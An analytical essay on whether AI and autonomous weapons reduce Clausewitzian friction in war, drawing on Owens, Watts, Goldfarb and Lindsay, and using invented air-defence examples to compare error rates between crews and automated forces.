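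The best measurement of what shared data can do is decades old. In the 1991 Gulf War, American F-15Cs, mostly with help from radar planes, shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without a loss. F-15s with a new data link called JTIDS later flew mock battles against much the same combination of F-15s and radar planes that had won in the Gulf. The link showed each pilot which aircraft were friendly and which targets the others in his group had chosen. The side with the link won by four to one or better. The aircraft were so similar that most of this advantage must have come from information.

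AI's other attraction is speed. Hughes describes an influential Chinese publication that predicts a "singularity" in war, when machines act and react too quickly for people to add anything useful to immediate decisions. If people are the slowest part of the system, removing them removes the delays they cause.

The Lowy Institute article says the Maven Smart System speeds up targeting decisions tenfold "without sacrificing analytical judgement". The gain in speed is plausible, given the pace of American strikes on the first day of the war with Iran, but the article gives no error rate to support the claim about judgement. The outdated record behind the Minab strike is a reason to ask for one, whatever part Maven played in the strike.

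Software is also easier to correct than soldiers' training. An army can fix a software fault overnight in every drone it can reach, but to fix a fault in training it has to retrain thousands of soldiers, some of whom will forget the lesson.

### Owens's promise and Watts's reply

Admiral William Owens, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s, was the best-known advocate of a transparent battlefield. In his introduction to Johnson and Libicki's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (1995), he described a "system of systems" that would connect all-weather sensors to precise weapons through networks that turned data into orders. He granted that nobody would ever understand a battlefield perfectly, but promised that the system would reduce fog and friction enough to give the United States a radical advantage, at least while its opponent had no such system.

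Owens was bolder in his book *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000). In a passage that Watts quotes, he wrote that the new technology challenged "all the hoary dictums about the fog and friction of war". Publishers Weekly's review noted that he by then ran an information systems company, which might explain some of his optimism.

Another reviewer, Schrage (2001), doubted in *War's Coming Digital Fog* that better data would settle disagreements. Currency traders all see nearly the same figures, yet for every buyer there is a seller who has reached the opposite conclusion. Commanders with the same perfect map could differ just as much about what to do. More communication can even cause delays. During one of the first battles of the Gulf War, almost everyone who needed a radio had one, but they all tried to talk at once, and it took hours to set an order of priority.

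Schrage also cites an accident over northern Iraq in 1994, when two American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. The crew of a radar plane was monitoring the area and had the kind of overview Owens wanted everyone to have. But the crew had seldom trained together, the helicopters' identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment apparently did not work, and the army and air force had not coordinated their flights.

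*Crack in the Foundation* (McMaster, 2003) found a contradiction in the Pentagon's plans for future war. The planners described enemies as adaptive and hard to predict, then assumed that American intelligence would predict them. McMaster, then an army lieutenant colonel, still thought that live imagery and a clear picture of friendly forces had made American units much more agile in Iraq that year.

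Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, published the first version of his reply in 1996. He traced friction to the physical and mental limits of people in combat, the scattering of information across places and times, and the nonlinearity of combat, in which tiny differences can have huge effects. He thought no technology could remove any of these.

Some of his evidence came from tests that began in 1981, in which American pilots fought more than 1,200 simulated air engagements. One side had a new missile that could hit aircraft beyond visual range. The missile helped, but the most important factor was situation awareness, a pilot's grasp of where everyone was and what they could do next.

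Watts and Owens agreed more than their language suggests. Watts accepted that technology could shift friction from one side to the other, and the four-to-one result is his own example. He thought this relative advantage was what mattered in battle, and that if an enemy acquired a similar data link, both sides would again have to rely on their pilots' abilities. Owens had attached much the same condition to his promise in 1995. So neither gives a reason to expect a lasting advantage when both sides have similar machines, though both sides could still make fewer mistakes than before.

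### How small differences grow

The toy model of an armed exchange is linear, so a small difference at the start stays small in proportion. If the opening attack is 101 units instead of 100, every later reply is 1 per cent larger.

A nonlinear system can turn a tiny difference in its starting point into a large difference in its result. One example repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting at 0.3000 gives about 0.55 after twelve steps, while starting at 0.3001 gives about 0.15. Chance plays no part, since exactly the same starting number always gives the same result. But nobody can measure a real starting point exactly, and each extra decimal place of accuracy keeps the forecast useful for only three or four more steps.

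Watts reports that in 1991 researchers at RAND found similar behaviour in a simple computer model of a land battle. Two forces, Red and Blue, wear each other down step by step. Blue calls for reinforcements when Red outnumbers it by four to one, and Red does so when its own advantage falls to 2.5 to one. Either side also calls for them after losing more than a fifth of its troops, and each withdraws when it reaches a further limit. When Blue started with 500 troops, Red could win with as few as 884 and lose with as many as 1,623. The winner changed repeatedly between those numbers, so giving Red more troops could turn its victory into a defeat.

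The researchers warned against assuming that real battles behave this way. Still, their result is directly relevant to autonomous weapons, because the model contained only rules, with no frightened or tired people. The erratic results came from rules that depended on the state of the battle, and they generally disappeared when the researchers scheduled the reinforcements in advance. An army could similarly make its drones more predictable by having them follow a fixed script, but they would then be much worse at responding to the enemy.

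### What remains when machines fight

Watts thought the presence of people was enough to keep friction from disappearing. That argument is weaker for two drone patrols over a strait, because nobody is aboard to panic. But people still design, load and repair the drones, and machines have limits too. A distant Shahed may occupy only two pixels in the image a small onboard computer processes. Mayhem stopped responding during a contest, and its team never established why.

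AI hardly changes how scattered information is in war. A drone has only the information that its makers loaded, its sensors detect and its links carry, and no sensor can detect what an enemy government intends. Some of the facts it needs do not exist when it takes off, such as a ceasefire that two governments agree to an hour later.

Nonlinearity also remains, and speed may make it a bigger problem. In the example with *x*, the two results were far apart after twelve steps, whether each step took a day or a tenth of a second. Faster machines take more steps before anyone can reassess the situation.

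Watts expected that when technology reduced friction in one area, friction would grow sharply in others, often in ways nobody could foresee. He said little about which areas those would be.

### Cheap prediction and expensive judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that machine learning makes prediction easier. Prediction, in their sense, is the part of a decision that uses data to fill in missing information. Easier prediction makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. They expect war with AI to involve "significant uncertainty, organizational friction, and chronic controversy", and they expect people to matter more.

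Judgment here means deciding how much each outcome matters. In the earlier air-defence example, firing made sense at a 9 per cent chance that the track was hostile if a mistake would kill a crew of two, but only at about 94 per cent if it might hit a full airliner. Better software can improve the estimate of that chance, but somebody still has to decide which deaths to count and how to weigh them, and must do so before launch if the weapon is autonomous.

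In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) adds that commercial AI relies on institutions that war lacks. Companies can gather data under common technical standards, enforce contracts and agree on what counts as success. In war, the enemy hides and falsifies data, and a country's own ministries, armed services and allies may disagree about the aim. Lindsay expects opponents to attack data and judgment by poisoning the data or moving the fight to places and kinds of target that are new to the software.

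He also compares war with eight conditions that favour machine learning, such as plentiful examples, clear feedback and a task that changes slowly. War meets few of them. Faster machines may make the task change more quickly, which could make the condition of slow change even harder to meet. Another condition, that the task should not need long chains of reasoning, is out of date, because language models now handle these much better than they did in 2023.

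Events in 2026 fit the argument fairly well. Ukraine has automated most of the work of intercepting a Shahed. Engineers have plenty of data from Russia's raids, and the judgment is easy because hardly anyone disputes that an attack drone over a city is a proper target. In Minab, by contrast, the data were seven years old. Lindsay thought the most promising uses of military AI were in logistics and administration, and he may have underrated narrow combat tasks like interception.

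### Who takes on the work

Lindsay cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable largely through repairs in the field. Helicopters took programmers out to Navy ships, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs, and neither would an exchange between drones that lasts seconds. Designers and maintainers therefore have to find the faults before the battle that would reveal them.

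AI may shift more work onto junior commanders than onto anyone else. In the late 1990s an American general, Charles Krulak, used the phrase "strategic corporal" for a low-ranking leader whose decisions can affect a whole war. James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, expects that such leaders will have to judge, during a fight, whether a prediction is reliable, whether acting on it would be ethical, and whether the system needs adjusting. He thinks this is probably too much to ask. Under pressure, they might alter an algorithm without permission and put their unit at odds with the rest of the army.

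Johnson uses Perrow's work on accidents to explain why reorganising the army may not solve this. Faults in a complex system require people on the spot who can improvise, while faults in a tightly coupled one require quick central control. Software that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both responses at once.

When machines save effort, militaries also tend to give people new tasks. Hughes, who flew attack aircraft, notes that as fighters became easier to fly, their pilots had to operate radar, then guided weapons, then electronic attack systems. He expects AI to raise demands on soldiers in the same way. But he also says that some bombers now need two crew members, while similar aircraft once needed nearly a dozen. Even if those two are as busy as ever, each flight puts fewer people in danger.

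Gardner (2024) finds in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* that new technologies appear to reduce some aspects of friction, amplify others and perhaps introduce new ones. The table applies that idea to fights between autonomous weapons.

| Source of friction | Effect of AI | Who deals with what is left |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, fear and panic | Falls | People who still work near the fighting |
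| Slow or garbled reports | Falls while the links work | Network maintainers |
| Losing track of one's own units | Falls while the links work | Data managers |
| Guessing what the enemy intends | Stays | Commanders |
| Weather, terrain and worn parts | Stays | Maintainers |
| Small differences with large effects | Stays, and may grow with speed | Commanders, who can only limit the damage |
| Deciding what counts as a target | Moves to before launch | Commanders and designers |
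| Checking whether a record is true | Moves away from the front | Data managers |
| Repairing faults during a fight | Moves to before the fight | Designers and maintainers |
| Judging when to trust the software | New | Junior commanders |
| Poisoned data and adversarial inputs | New | Designers and data managers |
| Secret programs reacting to each other | New | Nobody, since no one can test both programs |
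| One fault in every weapon at once | Much greater than before | Designers and maintainers |

Moving friction can itself be a gain, because a designer who sets a threshold in an office has weeks to think and colleagues to ask, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. But the designer has to guess what will be flying in combat. Work done in advance is therefore far better suited to recurring problems, such as telling a Shahed from a bird, than to a combination of faults that nobody has seen before.

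### What would count as a reduction

Nobody has a direct measure of friction, so Watts suggested two substitutes: the time a side needs to complete a decision cycle and the number of workable options it has. Options matter because knowledge can be useless without them, as when a pilot knows exactly where a missile is but can no longer avoid it. Using these measures, he judged that friction had played about as large a part in the Gulf War as in the German invasion of France in May 1940, despite the coalition's satellites and radar planes. This was a rough historical judgement, and he admitted that the measures leave some things out, such as whether a war's methods suit its political aims.

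Errors are easier to count, but there are several ways to count them. In an invented example, the crews of an air-defence force fight 200 engagements a month and fire at the wrong object in 2 per cent of them, with each crew making its mistakes independently. After the force automates, its error rate in an ordinary month falls to 0.4 per cent, and it fights 2,000 engagements because they are cheaper and quicker. But in one month out of 100, on average, a faulty update makes every weapon misjudge the same kind of aircraft, and the error rate rises to 10 per cent.

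| | Crews | Automated force |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements per month | 200 | 2,000 |
| Errors per 100 engagements | 2 | about 0.5 |
| Average errors per month | 4 | about 10 |
| Errors in the worst month of 100 | about 10 | about 200 |

The force's engineers could truthfully report that they had cut the error rate by three-quarters, even though the force would make two and a half times as many errors as before and its worst month would be about 20 times as bad.

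Much of the harm comes from the extra engagements. If the automated force fought only 200 a month, it would average one error instead of four. Its worst month would still have about 20 errors, twice as many as the crews' worst, because a shared fault affects every weapon. Similarly, if a staff using Maven picks targets ten times as fast and strikes them all, it has to cut its error rate by 90 percent to keep the total number of errors the same.

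More engagements per month could still be worth it if they ended the war sooner. Ten months with the crews would produce about 40 errors, while three ordinary months with the automated force would produce about 24. Lindsay instead expects an enemy facing machines to avoid decisive battles, drag the war out and attack civilians. He sees signs of this in the American drone campaigns, though the opponents there had no comparable machines.

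The best measure of error depends on the decision. An officer choosing between a crew and a machine for one task should look mainly at errors per engagement. The danger to people who live or fly near the fighting depends on the total number of errors. Two governments in a crisis have most reason to fear the number in the worst month, since 200 mistaken shots look much more like a deliberate attack than four do.

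The worst month is also the hardest to find by testing. A fault that appears in one month out of 100 has an 89 per cent chance of not appearing during a year-long trial.
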